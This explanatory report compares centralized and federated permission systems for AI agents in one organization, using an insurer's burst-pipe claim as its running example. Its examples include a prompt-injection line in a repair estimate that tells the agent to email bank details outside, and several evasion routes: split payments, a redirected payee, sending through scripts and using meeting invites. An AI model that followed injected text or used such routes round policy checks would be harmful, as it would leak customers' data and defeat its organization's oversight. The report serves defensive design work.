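# Centralized and federated permissions for AI agents within one organization

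## What does it mean to centralize or federate the permissions of AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it act on other systems as well as write text. For example, it can look up a record, change a database entry, send an email or start a payment. An organization that runs such agents must decide what each one may do, which data it may read and which keys and passwords it may use, and must have a way to revoke those permissions. Under centralized permissioning, one authority in the organization sets the rules and approves or denies requests for all agents. Under federated permissioning, departments do this for their own agents or data, within organization-wide rules.

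Many of the difficulties with agent identity have troubled identity management for decades, according to a post by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Part of the problem is new, and NIST has treated it as an open question. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, asked the public how an organization can limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

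### One request for a customer file

An insurer might have 300 agents across its claims, finance and personnel departments. A policyholder reports water damage from a burst pipe, and a claims employee asks an agent to check whether the policy covers it. The agent needs the policyholder's file to do this.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and starts again. Ordinary software around the model, called the "harness", turns its output into actions and feeds the results back. To read a customer's file, for example, the model writes a request as structured text and the harness sends it on, so the model never accesses the customer database directly. A tool call is one request by an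 agent to read, change or send something outside the model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), treats the tool call as the moment to check permission. The review includes reads that look harmless, since a read needs permission just as a payment does, even if a mistake does less harm.

The request comes with a credential, which is a key, password or token that proves identity or carries permission. Authentication establishes that this particular claims agent sent the request. Authorization determines whether that agent may read this file for this task. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the two because they fail in different ways, and an agent with a valid token may still lack authority for a specific request. If one of the insurer's personnel agents requested the same customer file, it would pass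 authentication but should fail authorization.

A policy engine makes the authorization decision. It is ordinary software that applies written rules to a proposed action and returns a decision such as allow or deny. An enforcement point, such as a gateway in front of the customer database or the database's own server, then carries out the decision. NIST separated these two roles in its 2020 publication on zero trust architecture, a way of designing networks so that a request isn't trusted just because it comes from inside the company. Suppose the insurer has a rule that a claims agent may read the files of customers whose open claims it handles. When the agent handling the burst-pipe claim requests that customer's file, the engine finds that the request meets the rule, and the gateway lets it through.

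The harness may offer the agent many more tools than the rules let it use. In their research survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) stress that the list of available tools shows what an agent can invoke, not what it is allowed to do. They call a single allowed operation a permission. A grant is the part of a user's authority that passes to the agent for one task, within the limits of company policy. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive step. The claims employee made a grant by assigning the task, but the insurer might still want an approval before any money leaves its account.

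### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

The principles behind such checks come from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). One of them, least privilege, means that every program and user works with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse. For instance, the claims agent can access the files for its own open claims but not the whole customer database.

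Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should distrust any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, because authority may have changed since. If the burst-pipe claim moves to another agent at noon, the first agent should not be able to use its morning permission to open the file that afternoon.

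A program can pass every permission check and still do harm on someone else's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave its name to a program that is led to use its permissions by someone who lacks them. The original case was a compiler with permission to write in its own directory, which also held the company's billing file. A user told the compiler to write debugging output to that file, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy traced the loss to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, and no way to keep them apart.

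Prompt injection is text in a document, message or tool result that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. The customer's file might contain a contractor's repair estimate with a line telling the reader to email the customer's bank details to an outside address. Surapani and colleagues classify this as a variant of the confused deputy, because the contractor has no permission to obtain the bank details but could get them through the agent's permissions. A permission check can therefore stop the attack by refusing the email, even if it doesn't recognize the line as malicious. The check gives no protection when the injected instruction requests something the agent is allowed to do, which is why the breadth of the agent's permissions matters so much.

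### Why agents strain these ideas

Least privilege requires someone to be able to state what permissions a job needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent with an Android app. A developer builds the app for a fixed set of functions and picks its permissions from a list, and anyone with the code can analyze whether the app needs them. An agent has no such fixed program because it works from a task described in everyday language, and that task can change.

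In their example, a user tells a browser agent to post a comment saying that the work is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a platform for software projects. The smallest workable policy lets the agent open that page and write in the comment box, but access nothing else in the user's session. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The old permissions no longer fit, and the agent has now read other people's text, which might distort any attempt to work out new ones. Wiping the agent's context and deriving a new policy is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned.

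Even a task that stays the same has no single minimum set of permissions. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It can process them locally or use a hosted service, which would disclose them to another party. Similarly, the insurer's agent might assess photographs of the damage with in-house software or send them to an outside firm. Rules that allow every plausible plan give the agent more permissions than any one plan needs, but if they allow only one plan, the agent will be stuck or have to wait for an employee as soon as that plan meets an obstacle.

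Complete mediation also gets harder because a check on the first call does not cover what happens later. Zhou and Zhang note that a single action can set off effects in several tools, agents and outside services, and that a queued message can outlast the approval under which the agent prepared it.

Forbidding agents from acting on anything they read would make them much less useful. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation has to change an agent's behavior, or the agent could not learn to use the tool. Similarly, an agent summarizing one issue may sensibly decide to summarize a second issue that the first depends on. They distinguish these cases from attacks by where the text came from and how far it changes the task, but current systems have trouble establishing where text came from. Zhou and Zhang base the distinction on authority, so that information may shape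 a decision without granting permission for anything. Under that rule, the agent may use the contractor's estimate to learn which pipe burst, but not as permission to email a stranger.

A model alone can't enforce that line reliably. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a guard which correctly refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time leaves 1% open to exploitation, and attackers can search systematically for inputs that look benign and get through. They doubt that anyone can build provable defenses on such a component. This is the main argument for making the policy engine ordinary software. The engine will apply its rules reliably, including any that are wrong.

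### Six powers that can sit in different places

A company usually centralizes some parts of its permission system and federates others. In NIST's architecture, the policy engine makes and logs each decision, the policy administrator generates the credential for the session, and the enforcement point opens or closes the connection. These are logical components, so one machine may do the work of several. Dividing the work further gives six powers, each of which can be central or local: writing rules, issuing credentials, deciding requests, enforcing decisions, revoking, and keeping records. The insurer might arrange them as follows.

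| Power | Fully central | Fully local | One mixed arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing rules | Head office writes every rule | Each department writes its own | Head office writes minimum rules; departments may add stricter ones |
| Issuing credentials | One identity system serves all 300 agents | Each department creates its own accounts and keys | One identity system; departments register their agents in it |
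| Deciding requests | One policy engine | One engine per department | Department engines apply common and local rules |
| Enforcing decisions | Head office runs the gateways | Departments run their own | Departments run gateways to a common specification |
| Revoking | Head office only | The owning department only | Either of them |
| Keeping records | One log | Three separate logs | Local logs, with copies in a central store |

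Federated permissioning requires some rules that apply across the organization. The fully local column has none, so it describes three separate systems. The last column is federated because it sets minimum rules that a department may tighten but not loosen. It is only one of many possible arrangements. If each of the six powers is either central or local, there are 64 combinations, and 62 of them are mixed.

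Someone who can change access rules may be able to gain more access than the rules currently give them. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that to know whether a person can read a file, one must also know whether that person can change the list of permitted readers, and then who can change the right to change it. They distinguished hierarchical control, where another authorization governs each one and the whole forms a tree, from self control, where each authorization names those who may change it. A head office at the top of a tree is an example of hierarchical control, while a claims department that keeps the access list for its own files comes close to self control.

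An agent's credentials determine whether the company can tell which agent did what. Reid and colleagues recommend registering agents in the organization's existing identity system with their own permissions, instead of letting them use shared accounts or an employee's login. With a shared account, investigators may identify a harmful action but find no one accountable for it. A department could follow this advice on its own, but head office might then have no list of the agents in use.

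One part of an organization can write the rules while another decides requests. The claims department could write rules for a central engine to apply, or head office could write rules and distribute copies to three local engines. Enforcement tends to happen in many places, whoever is in charge. NIST compares the usual checkpoint to airport screening: everyone who passes it counts as trusted in the boarding area, and the checkpoint can't control what they do there. NIST advises putting enforcement close to each resource so that the trusted area stays small. An insurer may therefore have dozens of enforcement points and still be centralized, because head office controls them.

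Revocation means withdrawing a permission or credential before it expires. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that this is difficult while someone is using a file, since waiting for the user to finish may be unacceptable and cutting access at once may be badly disruptive. Reid and colleagues add that in long chains of agents, revocation has to interrupt work already in progress, because a check at the start of the task happens too early to detect a later withdrawal. NIST assigns revocation to the policy engine along with other decisions, but there is reason to consider it separately because it only removes permission. Letting both head office and the claims department revoke permissions risks an interruption at worst, whereas letting both issue credentials adds a second place where excess permission can be granted.

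Records matter most when work passes between departments. If the claims agent hands the burst-pipe case to a finance agent for payment, the claims log shows the handover and the finance log shows the transfer, but a reader can't tell from either log alone why the money was paid.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principles do not settle which column is best. They wanted protection mechanisms small and simple enough to inspect line by line, which favors one engine over three. They also wanted to minimize the machinery that all users share and depend on, because satisfying every user is harder than satisfying a few. A single engine for claims, finance and personnel fits the first principle well but the second poorly.

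### An orchestrator is not a policy engine

People who build multi-agent systems also use "central control" to mean control by an orchestrator agent, which splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents. The insurer's orchestrator might receive the burst-pipe claim, have one agent check the policy and another estimate the damage, and have a finance agent prepare the payment. The orchestrator is central because all the work passes through it, but it is also a language model, so the contractor's line about bank details can steer it just as it can steer any other agent.

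Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties to a tool call in layers, from the human user and the organization that deploys the agents, through the orchestrator and its sub-agents, down to the tools. They do not inherently trust the orchestrator to make decisions, so a policy engine must check its proposals against identity, delegated authority, policy and the origin of the text behind them. The policy engine does not plan or assign work, and it should give the same answer whenever the rules and inputs are the same. An insurer that lets its orchestrator approve tool calls is using a model for a job that, according to the argument from the 99% guard, requires rule-based software.

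A company can have either one without the other. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, online marketplaces, financial firms and startups, and found that as of mid-2026 organizations seldom built systems of deliberately connected agents. Coding tools that start worker agents were an exception. Elsewhere, agents serving different employees might interact only through shared documents, calendars or code. If the insurer fits this pattern, most of its 300 agents would have no orchestrator, but all of them would still need permissions.

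### Two uses of "federated"

Reid and colleagues use "federated governance" only when several organizations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. They use "singular governance" when one organization governs every agent, so the insurer's governance is singular however it divides the six powers. In this report, "federated" describes arrangements among departments of one organization.

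The insurer's management can overrule the claims department, replace its rules overnight and shut down its agents. A company in a federation of companies cannot do this to its partners and must rely on the participation agreement or a mediating party. Federating departments is therefore a choice that head office can reverse. Head office has no such authority outside the company, and Reid and colleagues warn that organizations may misjudge where that boundary lies. If the policyholder sends a personal AI agent to pursue the burst-pipe claim, for example, the insurer's agents are dealing with an agent that nobody at the insurer controls.

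## How does a central policy engine check what agents do?

Suppose the insurer chooses the fully central arrangement, in which one policy engine decides requests from all 300 agents. The claims agent proposes to pay a plumber $320 for an emergency repair to the burst pipe. The request then goes through seven steps.

1. The harness sends on the model's call, which names the payment tool, the payee and the amount, with a token that identifies the agent.
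2. The enforcement point, a gateway in front of the payment tool, holds the call until the engine has answered.
3. The engine collects the facts it needs. The token gives the agent's department and the call gives the amount, but other systems have to supply the rest, such as whether this agent handles this claim.
4. The engine tests the facts against the rules.
5. It returns its decision to the gateway.
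6. After an allow, the identity system issues a credential that works for this payment and soon expires. After a deny it issues nothing, so an agent that finds a way around the gateway still can't log in to the payment system.
7. The engine records the request and the decision, including denials.

*Authorization and Governance for AI Agents* (ashwinijwaghmare7, 2026), a blog post on Microsoft's security community site, describes a proof of concept that follows much the same path, but without the separate credential in step 6. Its engine checks data boundaries first, then the user's role, then spending thresholds, and considers human approval last. Because of this order, a manager can approve an unusually large purchase but can't approve a data transfer that company policy rules out. The record lists the agent, the user, the action, the resource, the decision, the rules behind it, and an identifier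 that links the entry to the tool's own log.

That design has a weakness at step 2, where the agent's own workflow asks the engine for permission and then calls the tool. The engine relies on the agent's description of what it is about to do, and the builder has to make sure that no branch of the workflow calls the tool without asking first. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) distinguishes voluntary compliance, where an agent calls the engine but could skip the call, from enforced compliance, where every action has to pass through the engine. The paper argues that only enforced compliance gives a company guarantees it can verify.

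### One rule and two payments

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, developed Cedar, an open-source language for permission rules. Its agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore, uses Cedar to check tool calls at a gateway. The following rule for the insurer's repair payments adapts a refund rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, with the gateway's address shortened:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
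  action == AgentCore::Action::"PaymentTool__pay_repair",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"claims-gateway"
) when {
  principal.hasTag("department") &&
  principal.getTag("department") == "claims" &&
  context.input.amount <= 500
};
```

The lines in round brackets set out who may act, which action the rule covers and where. The lines after "when" add conditions. The $320 payment to the plumber meets all of them, so the engine allows it. A payment of $4,800 for new flooring fails the last condition, and Cedar denies any request that no rule permits. The insurer can also write "forbid" rules, and one matching forbid rule overrides every permit.

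The model can't change the department, which comes from the signed token, but it does supply the amount, and it might have misread an invoice or followed an injected instruction. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the gateway will reject an amount outside the permitted range regardless of why the model wrote it. But the rule above doesn't restrict the payee, so if a line in the contractor's estimate redirects the $320 to another bank account, the payment still goes through.

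AWS chose Cedar partly because software can analyze its rules. The language has no loops and keeps no record of earlier requests, so AWS's tools can turn a set of rules into logical formulas. The tools use these formulas to check for rules that conflict, permit everything or permit nothing, and to compare old and new versions. In one AWS example, someone adds a condition to the exception in a rule about bulk discounts. The exception then applies less often, so an order for 73 limited-edition items that was previously denied is now allowed. The analysis flags the new version as more permissive, even though the edit looks stricter.

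The engine can't detect whether a consistent rule matches what its author intended. AWS's refund example states a limit of "$500 or less" but tests for amounts below 500, so the engine would deny a refund of exactly $500.

### Allowed calls that add up to a leak

Cedar keeps no history, so the same request always gets the same answer. A Cedar rule can't depend on what the agent did five minutes ago unless other software keeps that history and supplies it with the request. Without that history, an agent could split the $4,800 for flooring into ten payments of $480, and all ten would pass.

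A leak can happen in the same way. The claims agent is allowed to read the customer's file, which holds bank details, and to email outside firms, because it has to arrange the repair. If it reads the file and then emails the bank details to a stranger, the engine allows both calls because each is permitted on its own. Taking away either permission would prevent the leak, but the agent could no longer do its job.

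Kaptein and colleagues, who all work at Kyvvu, a company developing a policy engine, propose rules that apply to the execution path, meaning the ordered list of steps an agent has taken on a task. They define each policy j as a function:

```
π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]
```

A is the agent and details about it, such as its registered purpose and risk class. P_i is the path up to step i, and s* is the action the agent proposes. Σ is a shared record covering all the company's agents, for example which kinds of data each has read. The function returns the probability that s* would violate policy j. It has to be deterministic so that an auditor who enters the same inputs gets the same score.

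An ordinary list of permitted tools is a special case of this function that uses only the agent and the type of action. It returns 0 for a permitted type and 1 for anything else. The Cedar rule above also uses the amount, but neither the list nor the rule uses the path.

The engine combines the scores of all policies into the probability that the action violates at least one:

```
v_i = 1 − ∏_j (1 − π_j)
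```

Two of the paper's example policies cover the email with the bank details. Suppose the insurer grades its data from 0 to 4 and gives bank details a 3. The exfiltration policy scores an outside email by dividing the highest grade the agent has read by the top grade. An email to the plumber scores 0/4 = 0 before the agent opens the customer's file and 3/4 = 0.75 afterwards. The approval policy applies to high-risk agents, and the insurer might class the claims agent as one. This policy returns 1 if the agent proposes an outside action with no human approval on its path, and 0 otherwise. Without approval, the email with the bank details gets a combined score of 1 − (0.25 × 0) = 1, so the engine blocks it or stops to ask a person.

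Once a manager has approved, the score is 1 − (0.25 × 1) = 0.75. If the insurer blocks everything above 0.7, the engine will reject an email that the manager approved. Small scores can also add up to a block. Ten policies that each return 0.1 combine to about 0.65, which is just below the insurer's threshold. The formula treats the policies as independent, so it will overstate the risk if all ten respond to the same feature of an email.

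In Kaptein and colleagues' design, the engine keeps a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity level of the data so far and whether anyone has given approval. This way, it doesn't have to reread the agent's whole history of steps each time it checks a new one.

Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiments. Kyvvu's engine treats the scores as grades of severity, because turning them into probabilities would take a large set of past runs in which people had marked the violations. The exfiltration policy also ignores what the email contains. After the agent has opened the file, a message asking the plumber to come on Tuesday scores the same 0.75 as one with the bank details in it. An agent that can write code might also send the email from inside a script that reaches the engine as a single step.

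### One decision instead of four

Tallam's *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) starts from the same leak and examines a company's other security controls. An agent's action typically passes through four of them, each with its own rules and log. A firewall checks whether two machines may connect, an identity system checks the token, an endpoint check covers the computer the agent runs on, and a data-protection system inspects what leaves the company.

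All four checks could approve the email with the bank details. The firewall permits connections to the mail server, the token is valid, and the computer meets the security requirements. The data filter might miss the account number if the agent has written it out in words. None of them has access to the agent's plan, its history, or the chain of people and agents that gave it its authority.

Tallam would move the decision to one "reasoning plane", a layer of software that has all of this information. It decides once and sends instructions to the other four planes, which are the network, identity, endpoint and data systems. For example, the identity system issues a narrower credential and the data system limits which files a search can return. Each system reports what it did, and the reports go into one record. By default, the action doesn't go ahead if a system that must act before the call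 can't carry out its instruction. The teams that run the four systems keep their equipment but no longer set policy separately.

Tallam calls the four-way arrangement "federated", but it divides power among types of equipment, not among departments. The argument shows that whoever decides needs the full context, but not that head office has to be the one deciding. If the claims department ran its own reasoning plane, that plane would have the plans and histories of all claims agents, and would lack context only when work crossed into finance or personnel.

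The reasoning plane can return six outputs besides a simple allow. A flat denial counts as a pause that never ends.

| Output | What happens | Burst-pipe example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | The agent stops until the engine resolves a question | The engine rechecks whether the claim is still open |
| Escalate | A person or another higher authority decides | A manager reviews the $4,800 payment |
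| Narrow | The agent continues with fewer permissions | After opening the customer's file, it loses outside email for the session |
| Modify | The engine rewrites the action | A stand-in code replaces the account number |
| Defer | The action waits for a stated event, up to a deadline | The payment waits for a security check on the agent's computer |
| Rollback | The agent returns to an earlier point, and software reverses what it can | The insurer cancels a payment order that the bank hasn't processed |

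Tallam's main answer to the leak is narrowing, which removes the agent's permission to email outsiders as soon as it opens the file, so no filter has to detect the bank details later. Like the exfiltration policy, this also blocks the harmless message to the plumber, unless the agent sends it before opening the file or a person approves it.

Tallam also ties approvals to the effect of an action, because an agent can often achieve the same effect with another tool. An agent that needs approval to email outsiders could invite them to a meeting and put the details in the invitation. Both actions send information out of the company, so both should need approval. Under the same principle, each of the ten $480 payments would need a manager's approval because it pays out money. Taken literally, so would the $320 payment. A running total for each claim would be more selective, but the engine would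 again have to remember earlier calls.

Tallam built the core of the engine and timed it over 20,000 repetitions with a policy of 32 clauses. The average decision took roughly 5 to 15 microseconds, depending on the length of the chain of authority, and 99% of decisions took less than 20. An agent's action usually takes between a tenth of a second and several seconds, so the decision itself adds almost no delay.

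That measurement excludes the slower work. Tallam estimates that issuing a short-lived credential takes tens of milliseconds and that classifying data in fine detail can take seconds. The design also needs the engine to run beside each agent, to avoid a network call at every check. A central engine of this kind would therefore be, in practice, many copies of the same software whose rules head office controls.

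Tallam tested the architecture with a program that simulated the agent and the four surrounding systems, not on a live agent benchmark. When Tallam replayed the read-then-send attack, the engine narrowed the agent's permissions as intended. This result shows that the code follows the design, but not how often real attacks would succeed. For a full trial, Tallam suggests building on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security tests.

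The engine is supposed to check an agent's work at seven points, from forming a plan to writing the record. According to Tallam, all software for running agents lets an engine intercept the tool call, but little of it exposes the plan. If the insurer adopted the design now, it could add memory to its checks on calls, but it could seldom check a plan before the agent started on it.

*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an engine with a simpler set of decisions. The engine first translates every event, whether a tool call or a message between agents, into one format that states who is acting, what they want to do, to which resource and in what context. It then returns "allow", "deny" or "approve", where "approve" suspends the action until a person agrees. A decision can carry obligations, such as hiding personal data or notifying someone. To let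 an agent read the customer's file with the account number masked, this engine would return "allow" with one obligation, while Tallam's would return "modify".

The common format would let an insurer that buys agents from several suppliers cover all of them with one rule. It also makes security depend on accurate translation. If the software mislabels an outside email as an internal note, the engine will apply the wrong rule to it.

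### Keeping keys away from the agent

A credential broker is a service that holds passwords and long-lived keys for agents. In the strictest version, the agent sends its call without a key, and the broker adds one after the engine allows the call. The key never enters the model's context, so injected text can't make the model reveal it. In a looser version, the broker gives the agent a token that expires soon and covers only a particular user or task.

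CNOE's *Unified Architecture* (2026), an open-source design for agents that take commands through workplace chat, is close to the looser version. When an employee sends a command in Slack, an identity server called Keycloak identifies the employee and issues a token for the request. Keycloak also stores tokens for outside services such as GitHub, and agents fetch tokens limited to that employee's permissions from it. An optional gateway can then check each call an agent makes through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Without the gateway, an agent is limited only by its token and any checks the tools make themselves.

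Google Cloud gives each agent a digital certificate and a token bound to that certificate, according to its *IAM policies overview*. The agent has to prove that it holds the matching key, so a thief who copied only the token could not use it.

These methods protect the credential, but they don't stop an agent from misusing the access it gives. An agent that has never had the payment key can still ask the broker to pay the wrong person, which makes the broker a confused deputy too. The broker therefore needs a policy engine to decide which requests it should serve.

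### Approving the token and approving the call

In enterprise-managed authorization, an extension of MCP, a company's identity provider decides whether a program may get a token for a particular tool server. This gives head office one place to connect or cut off each tool. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes a similar control, in which administrators can set policies that block agents from being issued tokens. Both controls act when the agent asks for a token, so a server that checks only the token will accept one already issued until it expires.

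Approval given when the token is issued comes before the agent has read anything. The claims agent might get its token at 9:00 and at 9:10 open the contractor's estimate, which contains the injected instruction. Nobody could have considered that instruction when approving the token. If the token lasts an hour and the agent makes 200 calls in that time, a single decision covers all of them.

The Microsoft community post describes a finance agent that has a valid token for the purchasing system. A user asks it to create an order for 70,000, which is over the approval threshold. The token shows that the agent can use the system, but only a check on the call itself takes the amount into account and holds the order until someone approves it.

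Tokens that expire sooner narrow the gap, and a token valid for only one call closes it, as in step 6 of the insurer's request path. Issuing a token for each call adds a few milliseconds per call and makes every call depend on the engine being available.

### What the large cloud platforms offer

AWS and Google both check individual tool calls at a gateway. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the Cedar-based service in thirteen regions in March 2026. The service checks all traffic through an AgentCore gateway, but the customer still has to close any other route to the tools. If the rules would always deny a tool, the gateway leaves it off the list it shows the agent. Administrators can describe a rule in English, and a language model translates it into Cedar, which analysis software then checks. In December 2026 AWS previewed separate identities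 for individual agents, limits on model spending and further rule checks, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026).

Google's equivalent is Agent Gateway. In a Google tutorial, the agents that a company has configured to use the gateway send all their outbound requests through it. The gateway authenticates each request and decodes MCP calls, so an administrator can permit one operation of a tool and refuse another. Google Cloud also offers "semantic governance policies", written in ordinary language, which are meant to keep tool calls in line with what the user wanted.

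Microsoft has focused more on identity and detection. According to its documentation, Agent 365, which became generally available in May 2026, supplies identity and policy functions but "doesn't enforce runtime behavior." Microsoft (2026) also planned a June preview of a feature that blocks coding agents when they show signs of malicious behavior, such as trying to take sensitive data. AWS and Google instead require permission for each call.

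Some of these systems bring uncertain judgments back into the decision. AgentCore rules can compare the score from an automated content check with a threshold, as the consultancy Classmethod found in a hands-on test (*I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*). Raghav and colleagues let rules use a threat score from a language model. An attacker can look for wording that gets a low score, which is also the weakness of the 99% guard. The insurer could limit the damage by using such scores only to deny calls that its written rules would otherwise allow.

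### Facts the engine does not have

AuthZed, which makes a rival system called SpiceDB, argues in *Policy Engines Don't Work for AI Authorization. Here's Why* (2026) that engines such as Cedar suit only decisions for which the request contains all the facts. It says that most access decisions depend on relationships, such as who belongs to which team and who has shared a file with whom, and that these change while an agent works. AuthZed also objects to the microsecond speeds that vendors quote, because someone has to collect and deliver the data before the engine can start.

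The point about speed is sound, and it applies to Tallam's measurements too. AuthZed's comparison of the two languages is less convincing. For a photo-sharing example, it counts 131 lines of definitions and 57 lines of data in Cedar, but only 20 lines of definitions in SpiceDB. It omits the data that SpiceDB also needs, such as a record that Alice belongs to a group. SpiceDB can also be a single service for the whole company, so AuthZed is arguing against one kind of central engine, which does not support leaving decisions to departments.

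Tallam proposes using a relationship system and a policy engine together. The relationship system, such as Google's Zanzibar or one of its successors, supplies the basic permissions of each person and agent. The policy engine then decides whether an agent may use its permissions at that point in its task. For the burst-pipe claim, the relationship system would show that the claims agent handles the case, and the policy engine would check the amount, the files the agent has opened and any approvals.

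This works for relationships that some system records, and the claims department keeps those records. If a supervisor reassigns the claim by phone at noon but doesn't update the system until evening, the central engine will apply the old assignment all afternoon. Other facts are never recorded. An adjuster may know that this plumber padded the last two invoices, but no rule can use that until somebody writes it down. Until then, the engine can take it into account only by sending the payment to the adjuster for approval.

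## How does a federated arrangement work, and how do local rules stay consistent?

In a federated arrangement, claims, finance and personnel would each run a policy engine that holds the department's own rules and a copy of head office's minimum rules. The adjuster who knows about the plumber's padded invoices could ask a colleague in claims to write a rule about them, and the claims engine could apply it the same day. This is simple until an agent needs something that another department controls.

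### The claims agent asks for a finance record

Suppose the claims agent needs to know whether the insurer paid this customer for a burst pipe last year. The answer is in a payment record that belongs to finance. The request might go as follows.

1. The agent calls finance's record tool and names the customer and the earlier payment.
2. The claims engine checks whether this agent may ask another department for data. If so, the claims gateway attaches a signed statement that the agent handles an open claim for this customer.
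3. Finance's gateway checks the signature and the agent's credential.
4. Finance's engine tests the request against finance's rules. One of them lets claims agents read the payment records of customers whose open claims they handle.
5. The same engine tests the request against head office's minimum rules.
6. If every test permits the read, the gateway returns the record. Both departments log the request under the same identifier.

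Step 3 is easy if all 300 agents are in one identity system, because finance can check the credential against it. If claims issues its own credentials, finance has to decide how far to trust claims. *Decentralized Trust Management* (Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy, 1996) gives a similar example with email, in which the recipient trusts Bob, the president of Bob Labs, to certify the keys of Bob Labs employees but no one else's. Finance could likewise accept credentials signed with the claims department's key only for claims agents, and its engine would reject one issued to a personnel agent.

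Finance also relies on the claims department for facts such as who handles the claim, so an outdated claims record would cause errors in finance's engine just as it would in a central one.

The request needs permission from both departments. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) propose an architecture for running agents across several "domains", each with its own rules. A request can cross from one domain to another only when the policies of both permit it. AWS does the same for requests between two customer accounts, according to Barking Iguana's *How IAM Policy Evaluation Actually Works*. Finance can still list its record tool in a company directory, because in Sharma and Shah's design, finding a tool does not give permission to use it.

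### When head office and finance disagree

Suppose head office has a minimum rule that forbids agents from reading the payment records of customers under fraud investigation, and this customer is under investigation. Finance's rule permits the read, so the outcome depends on how the engine combines the two rules.

| Head office | Finance | Any denial wins | Local rule wins | Any permit wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
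| Forbids | Permits | Deny | Allow | Allow |
| Permits | Forbids | Deny | Deny | Allow |

If a denial always overrides a permit, finance can tighten the central rules but can't loosen them, so they act as minimum rules. If local rules override central ones, the central rules are only defaults. That might suit a rule about office hours, but it would let finance or any other department opt out of the fraud rule. If a permit always overrides a denial, neither side can restrict what the other permits. The version of XACML, a standard language for access rules, published by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2013) includes both "deny-overrides" and "permit-overrides", so an organization can't assume that every engine resolves conflicts the same way.

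If the departments put their rules in one pool, denial-wins is not enough to protect each department's data. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit matches and no forbid does, so a claims rule permitting its own agents to read payment records would give them access to finance's data even if finance had never agreed. The insurer can prevent this by restricting who may write permits for which data, or by evaluating each department's rules separately and requiring both to allow the request.

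In AWS Organizations, for example, which large customers use to manage many cloud accounts, a user can usually do only what both the central and local policies allow. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, the central policies limit what users in an account may do but do not grant any permissions. They must also explicitly allow an action at every level, from the root of the organization down to the account.

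This lets head office cut off everyone's access by accident. AWS attaches a default rule at each level that allows everything. If an administrator removes it at one level without a replacement, every account below that level loses all access, according to AWS's *SCP evaluation*. No department could restore access with a rule of its own.

A central ban can also be too broad. The insurer's fraud team might run an agent that needs the records the fraud rule protects. Finance can't grant an exception, so head office has to write one into its rule. In Cedar, head office would add an "unless" clause for the fraud team's agent. AWS notes that such a clause only stops the ban from applying and doesn't grant access, so finance would still have to permit the read.

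AWS used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar reaches the same decision regardless of the order in which departments load their rules.

### Decentralized trust management

Researchers worked out much of this in the 1990s, for people and programs that held cryptographic keys. Certificates then usually linked a key to a name, so a program that received a signed request could find out who had signed it but had to look up separately what that person was allowed to do. Blaze and colleagues pointed out that this lookup could be as much of a security risk as identifying the key, and that every application had to build its own. They also objected to plans for one worldwide tree of certifying authorities, because it would force competing companies to trust each other indirectly.

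The PolicyMaker system linked a key directly to actions. For example, a key might be valid for signing purchase orders up to $500 alone, or up to $5,000 with a second authorized signature. Each organization's own policy was the starting point for every decision. The organization could rely on outside parties for some questions and limit how far it trusted them.

PolicyMaker accepted rules in several programming languages. Its successor, KeyNote, used one language for both local policies and the signed credentials that people sent each other (Blaze, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1999, *The KeyNote Trust-Management System Version 2*). KeyNote also guaranteed that removing a statement could never increase anyone's permissions, so a credential lost on the network might block a legitimate request but could not cause a dangerous one to be approved.

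Because of that guarantee, KeyNote cannot have a denial that overrides other statements. When several of an authority's statements apply to a request, KeyNote takes the most permissive result. Along a chain of statements, it takes the least permissive link. An insurer using KeyNote would therefore have to build its fraud rule into the chain. The root policy at finance's gateway would authorize finance's key only for customers who are not under investigation, and every permission that finance signed would inherit that condition. This works only if no other statement in the root policy bypasses the condition.

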